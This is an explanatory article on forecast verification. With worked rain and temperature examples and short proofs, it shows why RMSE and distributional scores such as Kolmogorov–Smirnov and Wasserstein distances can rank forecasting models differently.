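# Why point accuracy and distributional fit can rank forecasting models differently, and how to report both

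## Point forecasts, forecast distributions and two ways of judging them

Forecast verification means comparing forecasts with what later happened. Weather services do it daily, economists and electricity planners do it when they choose between models, and researchers who use language models to predict survey answers have recently started doing it too. Most of this work relies on error scores, which measure the gap between each forecast and its own outcome. The best known is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap.

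Another kind of score ignores which forecast goes with which outcome. It treats all the forecasts as one distribution and all the outcomes as another, and measures how closely the two match. A model can do very well on one kind of score and badly on the other. This conflict has a mathematical cause, which a few definitions are enough to show.

### A case, its outcome and its forecasts

A case is one thing to forecast, such as tomorrow's rain in a particular town, a shop's sales next Monday, or one respondent's answer to one survey question. Each case has one outcome, the value that turns up later. A forecast distribution fully describes the forecaster's uncertainty about the outcome by giving a probability for every possible value. A point forecast is a single number for the same case.

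Take rain. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, describe a showery weather system for which the forecaster puts the chance of any rain at 65%, of more than 5 mm at 23% and of more than 10 mm at 2.5%. A compact way to write down such a forecast is the cumulative distribution function (CDF), which gives, for each value x, the probability that the outcome Y is no larger than x:

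F(x) = P(Y ≤ x)

Here F(0) = 0.35, the chance of a dry day, while F(5) = 0.77 and F(10) = 0.975. The curve rises towards 1 as x grows. A CDF can also describe existing data, such as a year of rain measurements, in which case F(x) is the share of measurements at or below x. Scores that compare two CDFs therefore apply to one day's forecast as well as to a thousand days of records.

Taggart and Loveday list several ways to reduce the rain forecast to a single number: the mean of the distribution (2.9 mm), its median (2.5 mm), its 90th percentile (7.0 mm), or a random draw from it. They note that none of these is the natural choice without an instruction about what the number is for. The textbook chapter *The statistical forecasting perspective* reflects common practice, which is to report the mean and occasionally the median.

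Even among scores that compare each forecast with its outcome, a ranking can depend on which number the forecaster chose to issue. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. A "statistician" knew how the simulation worked and issued the true mean for each day, an "optimist" always issued 5, and a "pessimist" always issued 0.05. The statistician had the lowest average squared error, at 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist had the lowest average absolute error, at 0.96, against 0.97 for the statistician and 4.35 for the optimist. The rankings differed because the mean of a distribution minimises expected squared error while the median minimises expected absolute error, and in this simulation the median was less than half the mean.

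### Spread, correlation and the conditional mean

Three more quantities come up constantly. The standard deviation measures how widely a set of numbers varies around its own average. For n outcomes y₁ to yₙ with average ȳ it is

s = √[ (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by the standard deviation of the outcomes. Forecasts with a ratio below 1 are under-dispersed, meaning they vary less than the outcomes do.

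Correlation measures how well forecasts and outcomes rise and fall together. With forecasts xᵢ, their average x̄, and the two standard deviations sₓ and s_y, it is

r = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / (sₓ s_y)

and it runs from −1 to 1. A forecaster who is exactly 10 degrees too warm every day has a correlation of 1 with the outcomes and is still 10 degrees out every day. For this reason the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of specialists in weather forecasts, lists bias, association (which correlation measures) and accuracy as separate attributes of forecast quality.

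The conditional mean is the average outcome given everything known when the forecaster issues the forecast. If I stands for that knowledge and the outcome can take a limited number of values y, then

E[Y | I] = Σ y · P(Y = y | I)

Suppose a storm will either cross the town tomorrow and drop 10 mm of rain or miss it and drop nothing, and the available information makes the two equally likely. The conditional mean is ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5 mm, an amount that falls in neither case. It is still the best point forecast under squared error, because a forecast of x has an expected squared error of ½x² + ½(10 − x)², which equals 25 + (x − 5)² and is smallest at x = 5. Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026), in *Expectations vs. Realities*, describe the same effect in time series, where many different futures can follow from the same past and their smooth average need not resemble any of them.

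Three forecasters predict four such days, two wet and two dry. The first forecasts the conditional mean every day. The second tosses a coin each morning and forecasts 0 or 10. The third also forecasts only 0 or 10, and happens to be wrong every day.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | RMSE | Standard deviation | Correlation with outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome (mm) | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | – | 5 | – |
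| Conditional mean | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 0 | undefined |
| Coin toss | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 7.1 | 5 | 0 |
| Always wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10.0 | 5 | −1 |

By RMSE the conditional mean comes first. Ignore which forecast belongs to which day, though, and the picture turns over. The coin-tosser's four numbers are two zeros and two tens, exactly like the outcomes, and so are those of the forecaster who was wrong every day. Both match the distribution of rainfall perfectly, while the forecaster with the lowest error has put every forecast on an amount that never falls. (Her correlation does not exist because her forecasts never vary, which makes the formula divide by zero.)

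### Three comparisons that share a name

People use "distributional fit" for at least three different comparisons, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The rain table compares the pooled distribution of point forecasts with the pooled distribution of outcomes. "Pooled" means taken across all cases, ignoring which number belongs to which case; statisticians call this the "marginal" distribution. Green and colleagues give a practical reason for working this way. In an ordinary time-series benchmark, each stretch of past data has a single recorded future, and a model supplies a single number for it, so the distribution of possible futures for an individual case can't be observed. The pooled distributions can be computed from the same files as the RMSE.

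They also point out that the pooled check is weak. A model can pass it and still match outcomes to the wrong cases, as the coin-tosser did. Failing it is more informative. If a model's values followed the right distribution in each case, the pooled values would follow the right overall distribution, so a mismatch in the pool means the model's distribution is wrong in at least some cases.

The pooled comparison is the main subject from here on, and the unqualified term "distributional fit" always refers to it.

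Sometimes the forecaster issues a whole forecast distribution for each case, which is then compared with that case's single outcome. One such comparison shows almost nothing about the quality of the forecast. For example, a dry morning is little evidence against a forecast that gave a 65% chance of rain. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, set out the standard procedure. A formula called a scoring rule turns each pair of forecast distribution and outcome into a penalty, and the average penalty over many cases ranks the forecasters. A scoring rule is proper if the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster states the distribution she believes. In meteorology, the most popular proper scoring rule for real-valued quantities is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Unlike the pooled comparison, this procedure compares each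 forecast with its own outcome. A forecaster who ignored the weather charts and issued the town's long-run rainfall distribution every day, known as a climatological forecast, would match the pooled outcomes but have a higher average penalty than a colleague who read the charts properly.

In survey research, a forecast distribution can also describe how a whole population will answer, for instance what share of a demographic group will choose each option. Researchers then compare the predicted shares with the observed ones. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) asked a large language model for such predictions for twenty demographic groupings per question. It grouped real respondents in the same way and measured the differences in mean and standard deviation between the predicted and observed distributions, as well as the overall distance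 between them. Each predicted distribution can be compared with the answers of hundreds of respondents instead of a single outcome. But the model does not predict any particular person's answer, so a good result does not show whether it could. The benchmark *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested both tasks and found that language models reproduce a group's answers far better than those of the individuals in it.

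### The joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes

All of these scores for point forecasts summarize the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, which records how often each forecast value occurred with each outcome value. *A general framework for forecast verification* (Murphy and Winkler, 1987) proposed basing the evaluation of forecasts on this distribution. Apart from the order of the cases, it contains everything relevant to the quality of the forecasts. RMSE averages over the pairs of forecasts and outcomes, while a pooled score uses only how often each forecast value and each outcome value occurred, regardless of how they were paired.

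In the four-day rain example, the coin-tosser's (forecast, outcome) pairs are (0, 0), (0, 10), (10, 0) and (10, 10), each on a quarter of the days. The forecaster who was always wrong has only (0, 10) and (10, 0), each on half the days. In both cases, the forecasts and the outcomes are each split evenly between 0 and 10, so a pooled score is the same for both forecasters. Their RMSEs differ because RMSE depends on how forecasts and outcomes are paired.

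Murphy and Winkler also split the joint distribution into factors, writing f for the forecast and x for the outcome:

p(f, x) = p(x | f) · p(f) = p(f | x) · p(x)

The first version combines the pooled distribution of forecasts, p(f), with the distribution of outcomes that followed each forecast value. Those outcomes show whether the forecasts are calibrated, that is, whether days with a forecast of 10 mm average 10 mm. The second version combines the pooled distribution of outcomes with the distribution of forecasts issued before each outcome, which shows how well forecasters told one kind of day from another. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) recounts Murphy and Winkler's observation that forecasts can discriminate perfectly between outcomes and still be uncalibrated. The forecaster who was always wrong is an example, because anyone who knew her record could swap her zeros and tens and have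 a flawless forecast.

The whole joint distribution is hard to report because it is so large. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, studied 590 forecasts of the daily high temperature in Oklahoma City. Day-to-day temperature changes spanned 73 whole degrees Fahrenheit, so a full table for one forecasting system would need 73 × 73 − 1 = 5,328 frequencies, about nine for every day of data. They grouped the changes into eleven bins, which reduced the number to 120.

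Even the coarse table contained information that the error scores did not. Brooks and Doswell compared statistical forecasts from two numerical weather models (the Limited Area Fine Mesh and the Nested Grid Model), the average of those two, forecasts by people at the local weather office, and persistence, which repeats the previous day's high.

| Forecast | RMSE (°F) | Forecast changes of about 20°F or more |
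|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 9.16 | 0 |
| Limited Area Fine Mesh | 4.48 | 21 |
| Nested Grid Model | 4.37 | 34 |
| Average of the two models | 4.04 | 24 |
| Human forecasters | 3.80 | 30 |
| What happened | – | 42 |

Averaging the two models cut the RMSE from 4.37 to 4.04, but it also cut the number of large swings forecast from 34 to 24, in a period that had 42. A user who cared about typical error would pick the average, while one who wanted large swings to appear about as often as they really do would pick the Nested Grid Model. This example is more an illustration than a measurement, because the counts are small and large swings are only one part of the pooled distribution. Accuracy can also improve without a loss of variety. The human forecasters beat the average on both measures, presumably because they added useful information to it.

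The persistence forecast is the worst in the table, yet its distributional fit is close to perfect when judged on temperatures. Its forecasts are the observed highs shifted by one day, so the pooled distributions of forecasts and outcomes must nearly coincide. Brooks and Doswell, however, tabulated changes from the previous day. Persistence always forecasts a change of zero, so on that scale its pooled distribution is a single value and fits very poorly. Its RMSE is 9.16 on either scale, because subtracting the previous day's temperature from both the forecast and the outcome does not change the error.

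## How RMSE, Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Wasserstein scores are computed

Suppose a thermometer reads 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 degrees at six successive hours, and three models forecast those readings the evening before. With only six readings, every score can be computed by hand.

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Model A | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
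| Model B | 4 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Model C | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Model A correctly forecasts rising temperatures, but all its values stay within one degree of the middle of the range. Model B forecasts exactly the six observed values, but each at the wrong hour. Model C forecasts the same six values from highest to lowest, so it predicts a cooling morning when the temperature rose.

### Errors, case by case

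RMSE and the mean absolute error (MAE) both start from the gap between each forecast xᵢ and its own outcome yᵢ:

RMSE = √[ (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² ]

MAE = (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

Model A's gaps are 4, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −4 degrees. Their squares average 42/6 = 7, so the RMSE is √7 = 2.65. Their absolute values add up to 14, so the MAE is 14/6 = 2.33. Model B's gaps are 4, −2, −2, 4, −2 and −2 degrees, which give an RMSE of √(48/6) = 2.83 and an MAE of 16/6 = 2.67. The absolute values of Model C's gaps are 10, 6, 2, 2, 6 and 10 degrees, which give an RMSE of 6.83 and an MAE of 6.

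RMSE and MAE are both in degrees and have no upper limit, but RMSE gives large misses more weight. Squaring makes a 4-degree miss count sixteen times as much as a 1-degree miss, while the absolute value makes it count four times as much. If a model is exactly right in 99 cases and off by 1,000 degrees in the hundredth, its MAE is 10 degrees and its RMSE is 100 degrees.

Statisticians have long argued over whether to use RMSE or MAE. Hodson, in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, argues that the choice depends on how the errors are distributed. If the errors are independent and all follow the same normal distribution, the model with the lowest RMSE is also the one that makes the observed data most probable. If they instead all follow the same Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, that model is the one with the lowest MAE. Daily rainfall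 tends to produce Laplace-like errors. Hodson also recounts that Ronald Fisher showed in 1920 that squared error was optimal for normal errors, but let Arthur Eddington add a footnote saying that absolute error often worked better in practice because real observations contain outliers.

### Distances between sorted lists

The distributional scores ignore the hours. Andrey Kolmogorov and Nikolai Smirnov developed theirs in the 1930s to test whether two samples came from the same distribution. The KS distance is the largest gap between F, the CDF of the forecasts, and G, the CDF of the outcomes:

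KS = max over t of |F(t) − G(t)|

For a list of numbers, each curve is a staircase that rises only at values in the list, so it is enough to check the gap on each step. For Model A:

| Range of t | Share of outcomes ≤ t | Share of A's forecasts ≤ t | Gap | Width × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 2/6 |
| 2 to 4 | 2/6 | 0 | 2/6 | 4/6 |
| 4 to 5 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 5 to 6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
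| 6 to 8 | 4/6 | 6/6 | 2/6 | 4/6 |
| 8 to 10 | 5/6 | 6/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 |

The largest gap is 2/6, so KS is 1/3. It occurs just below 4 degrees, where a third of the readings but none of the forecasts are lower, and again just above 6 degrees, where all the forecasts but only two thirds of the readings are lower.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far values must move to turn one distribution into the other. W1 is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by pairing each forecast with one outcome and using each outcome once. W2 instead minimises the average squared distance and then takes the square root. There is no need to search every pairing, of which there are 720 for six forecasts. *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi, 2015) includes a proof that, for single numbers, the optimal pairing joins the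 smallest forecast to the smallest outcome, the next to the next, and so on. This is because uncrossing two crossed pairs never increases either average. For example, pairing forecasts 1 and 3 with outcomes 4 and 2 gives a total distance of 3 + 1 = 4, while pairing them with 2 and 4 gives 1 + 1 = 2.

Write x₍ᵢ₎ for the i-th smallest forecast and y₍ᵢ₎ for the i-th smallest outcome. Then

W1 = (1/n) Σ |x₍ᵢ₎ − y₍ᵢ₎|

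W2 = √[ (1/n) Σ (x₍ᵢ₎ − y₍ᵢ₎)² ]

Model A's forecasts and the outcomes are already in ascending order, so sorting leaves every pair intact. W1 therefore equals the MAE, 2.33, and W2 equals the RMSE, 2.65. For any model, W1 can't exceed the MAE and W2 can't exceed the RMSE, because pairing by hour is only one of the possible pairings. Yang and Chen (2026) prove the W2 bound in *Wasserstein Target Diagram for Model Evaluation* and show that W2 equals RMSE only when forecasts and outcomes run in the same order. Models B and C both sort to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, the same as the outcomes, so their KS, W1 and W2 are all zero.

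W1 is also the area between the two staircases. The last column of Model A's table adds up to 14/6 = 2.33, the same as the result from the sorted lists. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) proves that the two calculations always agree. Both measure the same region, but the table uses vertical slices (the gap in share at each temperature) and the sorted lists use horizontal slices (the gap in temperature at each share). KS is the height of the tallest vertical slice.

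When the lists have different lengths, sorting still works, but some values have to be split between pairs. For example, with forecasts 1 and 5 and outcomes 0, 3 and 6, each forecast has a weight of 1/2 and each outcome a weight of 1/3. The lowest third of the weight pairs 1 with 0, the next sixth pairs 1 with 3, the next sixth pairs 5 with 3, and the top third pairs 5 with 6. W1 is 1 × 1/3 + 2 × 1/6 + 2 × 1/6 + 1 × 1/3 ≈ 1.33. Yang and Chen give the general formula for W2, which weights squared gaps in the same way.

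Wei, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Probabilistic Repair Logistics Modeling for Utility-Scale PV Inverter Fleets Using Event-Driven Simulation*, simulated how long a repair centre takes to fix inverters, the devices that convert a solar plant's output for the grid. They had 43 real repair times, from 1 to 690 days, but no simulated repair corresponded to a particular real one, so they could not compute an error score. They used W1 instead, sorting both lists and adjusting the simulation to bring W1 down. The final W1 was 53.3 days, the average difference between simulated and real repair times of the same rank. That is a quarter of the mean repair time of 216 days, which is not a close match, but a simulation that returned 216 days every time would have had a W1 of about 152 days.

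### A perfect fit without skill

The comparison of scores is more useful if it includes a forecaster who knows only that the readings average 5 degrees and predicts 5 every hour.

| | RMSE | MAE | KS | W1 | W2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.65 | 2.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 2.65 |
| Model B | 2.83 | 2.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model C | 6.83 | 6.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 5 | 3.42 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 3.42 |

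Model A has the lowest RMSE, but Model B's is only 7% higher, and B reproduces the distribution exactly. Anyone who wants realistic values, including the cold start and the warm finish, might well prefer B. Model C has the same perfect distributional scores as B, but its RMSE is twice that of forecasting 5 every hour.

A shuffling test shows whether a score depends on the match between forecasts and cases. It randomly reassigns the forecasts to the cases and recomputes the scores. KS, W1 and W2 stay the same because shuffling doesn't change the sorted list of forecasts. RMSE normally rises if the forecasts contained information about individual cases. For six cases, the average squared error over all 720 orderings can be calculated exactly. Each forecast is paired with each outcome equally often, so this average equals the mean squared gap over the 36 possible pairs. Taking the square root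 puts it on the same scale as RMSE.

| | RMSE as issued | RMSE after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.65 | 3.51 |
| Model B | 2.83 | 4.83 |
| Model C | 6.83 | 4.83 |
| Always 5 | 3.42 | 3.42 |

Shuffling raises the RMSE of A and B, so both had some skill. It lowers the RMSE of C, which was worse than chance. Shuffled B is the clearest example of a perfect distributional fit with no skill. Its KS, W1 and W2 are zero, but its RMSE is 4.83, well above the 3.42 from always forecasting 5. The size of the increase does not measure skill. B's RMSE rises more than A's because B's forecasts vary more, even though A's correlation with the outcomes is 0.96 and B's is 0.66.

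Yang and Chen ran essentially the same test on a larger scale. They drew 1,000 observations from a normal distribution with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, then independently drew nine sets of 1,000 predictions. The set drawn from the same distribution as the observations had the lowest W2, 0.17, which was above zero only by chance. Its RMSE was 2.82, close to √2 times the standard deviation, as expected for independent values. The narrowest set, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, had a W2 of 1.33, but its RMSE works out to only about 2.1 because its values stayed near the observations' mean. RMSE and W2 therefore ranked these two sets in opposite orders, although neither set contained any information about the observations.

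Astronomers have run into a related problem with real models. A galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light, indicates its distance, and large surveys have to estimate redshift from the galaxy's brightness in a few colour filters. *Diagnosing the Effects of Spectroscopic Training Set Imperfection on Photometric Redshift Performance* (Crafford, Malz and colleagues, 2026) includes a control method, trainZ, which ignores those measurements and gives every galaxy the same forecast distribution, copied from the training data. This amounts to a climatological forecast. In an earlier comparison by some of the same researchers, trainZ beat the real estimators on nearly every score, because the training galaxies were representative of the test galaxies. It did badly on scores for point estimates and on one score for forecast distributions. The scores on which it did well evaluated whole distributions,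 not pooled point forecasts, but good results on them could also be achieved by matching the population without distinguishing individual galaxies.

### When KS and Wasserstein disagree

KS and W1 both compare pooled distributions, but they can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose all outcomes lie between 100 and 101. One model's forecasts are all 2 too high, so they lie between 102 and 103. A second model is exactly right in 99% of cases and 1,000 too high in the other 1%. The first model has the worse KS score (1 versus 0.01) but the better W1 score (2 versus 10).

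| | Every forecast 2 too high | 1% of forecasts 1,000 too high |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 2 | 100 |
| MAE | 2 | 10 |
| KS | 1 | about 0.01 |
| W1 | 2 | 10 |
| W2 | 2 | about 100 |

The model that is always 2 too high gets the worst possible KS score, 1, because all of the outcomes and none of the forecasts are at or below 101.5. It would also score 1 if every forecast were 2,000 too high, because KS does not measure how far apart the two distributions are once they stop overlapping. W1 is 2 because every value has to move 2 units. According to *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs* (2021), W1 equals the difference between the means whenever one distribution lies wholly above the other.

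The model with the rare enormous errors has a nearly perfect KS score. Its cumulative curve falls at most 0.01 below the outcomes' curve, because only 1% of its forecasts have those errors. But that gap extends over 1,000 units, so its area is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. *Recovering Counterfactual Distributions via Wasserstein GANs* (2026) explains that one far outlier among N values shifts the cumulative curve by only 1/N, while its contribution to W1 grows in proportion to its distance. W2 grows faster still because it squares the distance. *The Wasserstein Distance for Mortality Comparisons* (2026) gives an example with ages at death, where moving a death by ten years counts as 10 under W1 and as 100 under W2 before the square root is taken. W1 can be read directly as a number of years.

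KS can also be large when the mismatch is too small to matter. Suppose a town is dry on 60% of days, and a model forecasts 0.01 mm on each of those days but is exactly right on the others. The share of values at or below zero is 0.6 for the outcomes and 0 for the forecasts, so KS is 0.6, while W1 is 0.006 mm. Pagès and Panloup (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and discrepancies versus Wasserstein distances*, give a similar example in which the Wasserstein distance shrinks to zero while KS stays at 1/2. This problem is common when a model produces continuous values but the real data contain many exact zeros or round numbers. *Void-and-Cluster Sampling of Large Scattered Data and Trajectories* (2019) rejects KS for this reason and uses W1 to check whether a small sample of a large data set kept its distribution of values.

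If all forecasts and outcomes lie within a range of width w, W1 cannot exceed w × KS, because the area between the curves fits inside a box of that width and height. Pagès and Panloup prove this for values between 0 and 1, where W1 is never larger than KS. The model with rare errors nearly reaches the limit, which is just over 10 because its values span about 1,001 units and its KS is 0.01. Without a fixed range, limiting W1 in terms of KS requires some other restriction on extreme values. A small W1 guarantees a small KS only if one of the distributions is smooth, without many identical values such as the zeros from dry days. Even then the guarantee is weak, because if the smooth distribution's density is bounded, KS is at most a constant times the square root of W1.

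KS is also most sensitive near the centre of the distributions and less so in the tails, according to *VERaiPHY* (2026), a guide to evaluating machine learning in physics. If both distributions put only 1% of their values above some point, the curves cannot differ there by more than 0.01, however different those extreme values are. Crafford and colleagues compared a distribution with a shifted copy and with a copy of the wrong width. The Wasserstein distance was roughly the same for both, but KS penalised the shift more. Widening a distribution around the same centre makes the curves cross in the middle, which keeps the gap between them small where it is usually largest.

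Switching from millimetres to inches divides RMSE, MAE, W1 and W2 by 25.4 but leaves KS unchanged. KS also stays the same if one takes logarithms of every forecast and outcome, because this preserves their order. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) notes that W1 does not share this property, so a ranking by W1 can change when an analyst switches to a log scale. For both rainfall and incomes, a KS of 0.1 means that the shares of forecasts and outcomes at or below some value differ by ten percentage points, but a W1 of 53 days and a W1 of 2.33 degrees have no common scale.

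### Order in time and links between variables

None of these scores, including RMSE, depends on the order of the cases. Two more forecasts for the six-hour morning show what the scores therefore don't measure.

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | RMSE | KS | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | – | – | – |
| Zigzag | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
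| Nearly steady | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0.17 | 1.33 |

Both forecasts miss by exactly 2 degrees every hour, so their RMSEs are equal, and the zigzag forecast scores better on both distributional measures. But the real temperature rose every hour, while the zigzag forecast falls in three of the five steps and the nearly steady one falls in only one. The nearly steady forecast would be more useful to someone deciding when to switch off the heating, although no score in the table favours it. For this reason Green and colleagues supplemented W1 with measures that compare whole trajectories, such as dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses the time axis to find the best alignment between two curves.

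Scoring each variable separately also hides the links between variables. Suppose two towns lie on the same river, and it rains in both on days 1 and 2 and in neither on days 3 and 4. A model forecasts rain for the upper town on days 1 and 2 and for the lower town on days 3 and 4. Each town's forecasts contain two wet days and two dry ones, matching the observations, so both KS distances are zero. But the model never forecasts rain in both towns on the same day, which is what causes the river to flood. RMSE for each town would reveal the bad forecasts for the lower town, but it would not distinguish a model that misses both towns on the same day from one that misses them on different days if the errors were the same size.

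Scoring several variables jointly is harder. KS counts the values at or below a point, which has no obvious meaning for pairs such as temperature and wind speed, and *VERaiPHY* warns that KS does not extend easily beyond one dimension. The Wasserstein definition still applies because it needs only a distance between points, but sorting no longer finds the optimal pairing. Ramdas and colleagues report that the known exact methods take time that grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of points, and that estimates from samples become less reliable as the number of variables rises.

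## Why the forecast with the lowest squared error varies too little

The forecaster who predicted 5 mm of rain every day had the lowest RMSE in the storm example, and her forecasts did not vary at all. Most forecasters know more than she did, so the forecasts that minimize their squared error vary somewhat. But as long as the forecasters can't be certain of the outcomes, these forecasts vary less than the outcomes do, so the pooled distributions of forecasts and outcomes cannot match. A few lines of algebra prove this and also give the exact increase in squared error that a better distributional fit requires.

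### The conditional mean has the lowest squared error

Let Y be the outcome of a case, I what the forecaster knows when she issues her forecast f, and m = E[Y | I] the conditional mean. The mean squared error (MSE) is the RMSE before taking the square root, so both put models in the same order. The error f − Y is the sum of f − m and m − Y, and its square is

(f − Y)² = (f − m)² + (m − Y)² + 2(f − m)(m − Y)

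Now average over all the outcomes that could follow from the same knowledge I. Neither f nor m changes, and m − Y averages zero because m is the average of Y, so the last term vanishes. The middle term becomes the variance of Y given I. Averaging over all cases as well gives

MSE = E[(f − m)²] + D*, where D* = E[Var(Y | I)]

A forecaster with knowledge I cannot reduce D*. The other term is the average squared distance between the forecasts and the conditional means, and it is zero only for a forecaster who issues m in every case. In the storm example, D* is 25. The coin-tosser's forecasts of 0 and 10 mm are always 5 mm from m, so her MSE is 25 + 25 = 50 and her RMSE is 7.1 mm, as in the four-day table.

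Green and colleagues prove that the same split holds for a forecast that depends partly on chance, provided that the randomness is independent of the outcome. Randomising therefore cannot lower the minimum squared error.

### Why the conditional mean varies less than the outcomes

Apply the formula to a forecaster who always issues the long-run average of Y. Her MSE is the variance of Y. Her average squared distance from m is the variance of m, because m has the same long-run average as Y. Therefore

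Var(Y) = Var(m) + D*

This is the law of total variance. It means the conditional mean has a smaller variance than the outcomes whenever D* is above zero, that is, whenever some uncertainty remains.

Suppose a town's weather charts look stormy on half of all days and settled on the other half. The chance of 10 mm of rain is 80% on stormy days and 20% on settled ones, and otherwise no rain falls. The forecast with the lowest squared error is the conditional mean, which is 8 mm on stormy days and 2 mm on settled ones, so its variance is 9 mm². On a stormy day, rainfall is 2 mm from the conditional mean with probability 0.8 and 8 mm from it with probability 0.2, which gives a variance of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 64 = 16 mm². Settled days give the same variance. Adding the forecast's variance of 9 mm² to this 16 mm² gives 25 mm², the variance of rainfall that is 0 mm on half of all days and 10 mm on the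 rest. The forecasts therefore have a standard deviation of 3 mm, compared with 5 mm for the rainfall, a spread ratio of 0.6.

Green and colleagues call D*/Var(Y) the conditional uncertainty gap. In this town, the gap is 16/25 = 0.64. The spread ratio of the conditional mean is always √(1 − gap). In most time series, the gap grows as forecasters look further ahead.

Their theorem concerns deterministic forecasts, meaning those that always give the same number for the same information. If the outcomes have a finite variance and the gap is above zero, no deterministic forecast can both minimise MSE and match the pooled distribution of outcomes. The proof has two halves:

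1. Only the conditional mean minimises MSE. Its variance is smaller than that of the outcomes, and two distributions with different variances are different distributions, so W1 between them is above zero.
2. A forecast that matches the pooled distribution has the same variance as the outcomes. It therefore differs from the conditional mean in some cases, and its MSE exceeds D* by its average squared distance from m.

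The argument already assumes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, so a better model can't avoid the conflict. Only more information about each case can help, by lowering D*. However, the theorem doesn't establish how large the conflict is. Gaps of 0.1% and 64% both meet its condition, and at 0.1% the mismatch would rarely matter.

### Splitting both scores into the same parts

Measuring the size takes a formula for each score. Write σf and σy for the standard deviations of the forecasts and outcomes, ρ for their correlation, and b for the bias, the average forecast minus the average outcome. Let f′ and y′ be the forecast and outcome after subtracting their own averages. The error in each case is then b + (f′ − y′). Squaring and averaging removes the cross term, because f′ and y′ both average zero, and leaves

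MSE = b² + σf² + σy² − 2ρσfσy

The last product comes from the definition of correlation, which makes the average of f′y′ equal to ρσfσy. Rearranging gives

MSE = b² + (σf − σy)² + 2σfσy(1 − ρ)

The three parts measure bias, a mismatch in spread, and imperfect correlation. *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026), a machine-learning paper on models that predict numbers, contains a full proof. Climate scientists know the formula before the rearrangement as the Taylor diagram, which Chen, King and Yu (2026) describe in *Taylor Diagram and Wasserstein Distance for Model Evaluation*. Without the bias, the formula is the law of cosines for a triangle whose sides are σf, σy and the RMSE that remains after removing the bias, and ρ is the cosine of the angle between the σf and σy sides.

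W2 needs no new derivation. It is the RMSE of the two lists after sorting, and sorting changes neither the averages nor the standard deviations. Only the correlation changes. The correlation between the sorted lists is the quantile correlation ρq, and so

W2² = b² + (σf − σy)² + 2σfσy(1 − ρq)

Yang and Chen credit this formula to Irpino and Romano, who published it in 2007, and label its parts bias, size and shape. If one distribution is a shifted or stretched copy of the other, as with any two normal distributions, ρq is 1 and the shape part is zero. Subtracting one formula from the other cancels the bias and the spread:

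MSE − W2² = 2σfσy(ρq − ρ)

The difference is never negative, since W2 can't exceed RMSE.

We can try the formulas on results from Chen and colleagues. Four models estimated the hourly cover of convective clouds, which form in rising warm air, at one site from January to September 2022. The outcomes came from a detailed climate simulation, not observations, and had a standard deviation of 7.645. The scores below exclude bias.

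| Model | σf | ρ | ρq | RMSE | W2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 5.72 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 5.09 | 2.79 |
| Boosting model, regional data | 3.94 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 6.51 | 4.65 |
| Boosting model, all data | 3.76 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 6.75 | 5.80 |
| Linear regression | 1.71 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 7.00 | 6.94 |

For the neural network, MSE minus W2² is 25.87 − 7.81 = 18.06, and the formula gives the same value. All four models' forecasts vary too little, and the models rank in the same order on both scores.

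### When two models swap places

Each model has an interval from its W2 to its RMSE. The two metrics rank a pair of models in opposite orders exactly when one model's interval lies strictly inside the other's. The model with the inner interval has the lower RMSE, and the other model has the lower W2. In the thermometer example, Model A's interval is the single point 2.65, which lies inside Model B's interval from 0 to 2.83. Some of the cloud models' intervals overlap, but none contains another, so the metrics don't rank any pair of them in opposite orders.

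By the decomposition, the interval's width in squared units is 2σfσy(ρq − ρ), so it is large for a model whose forecasts vary a lot, have a distribution of about the right shape, and correlate poorly with the outcomes. Two models swap ranks only if the one with the worse MSE has the wider interval, and the widths differ by more than the MSEs do.

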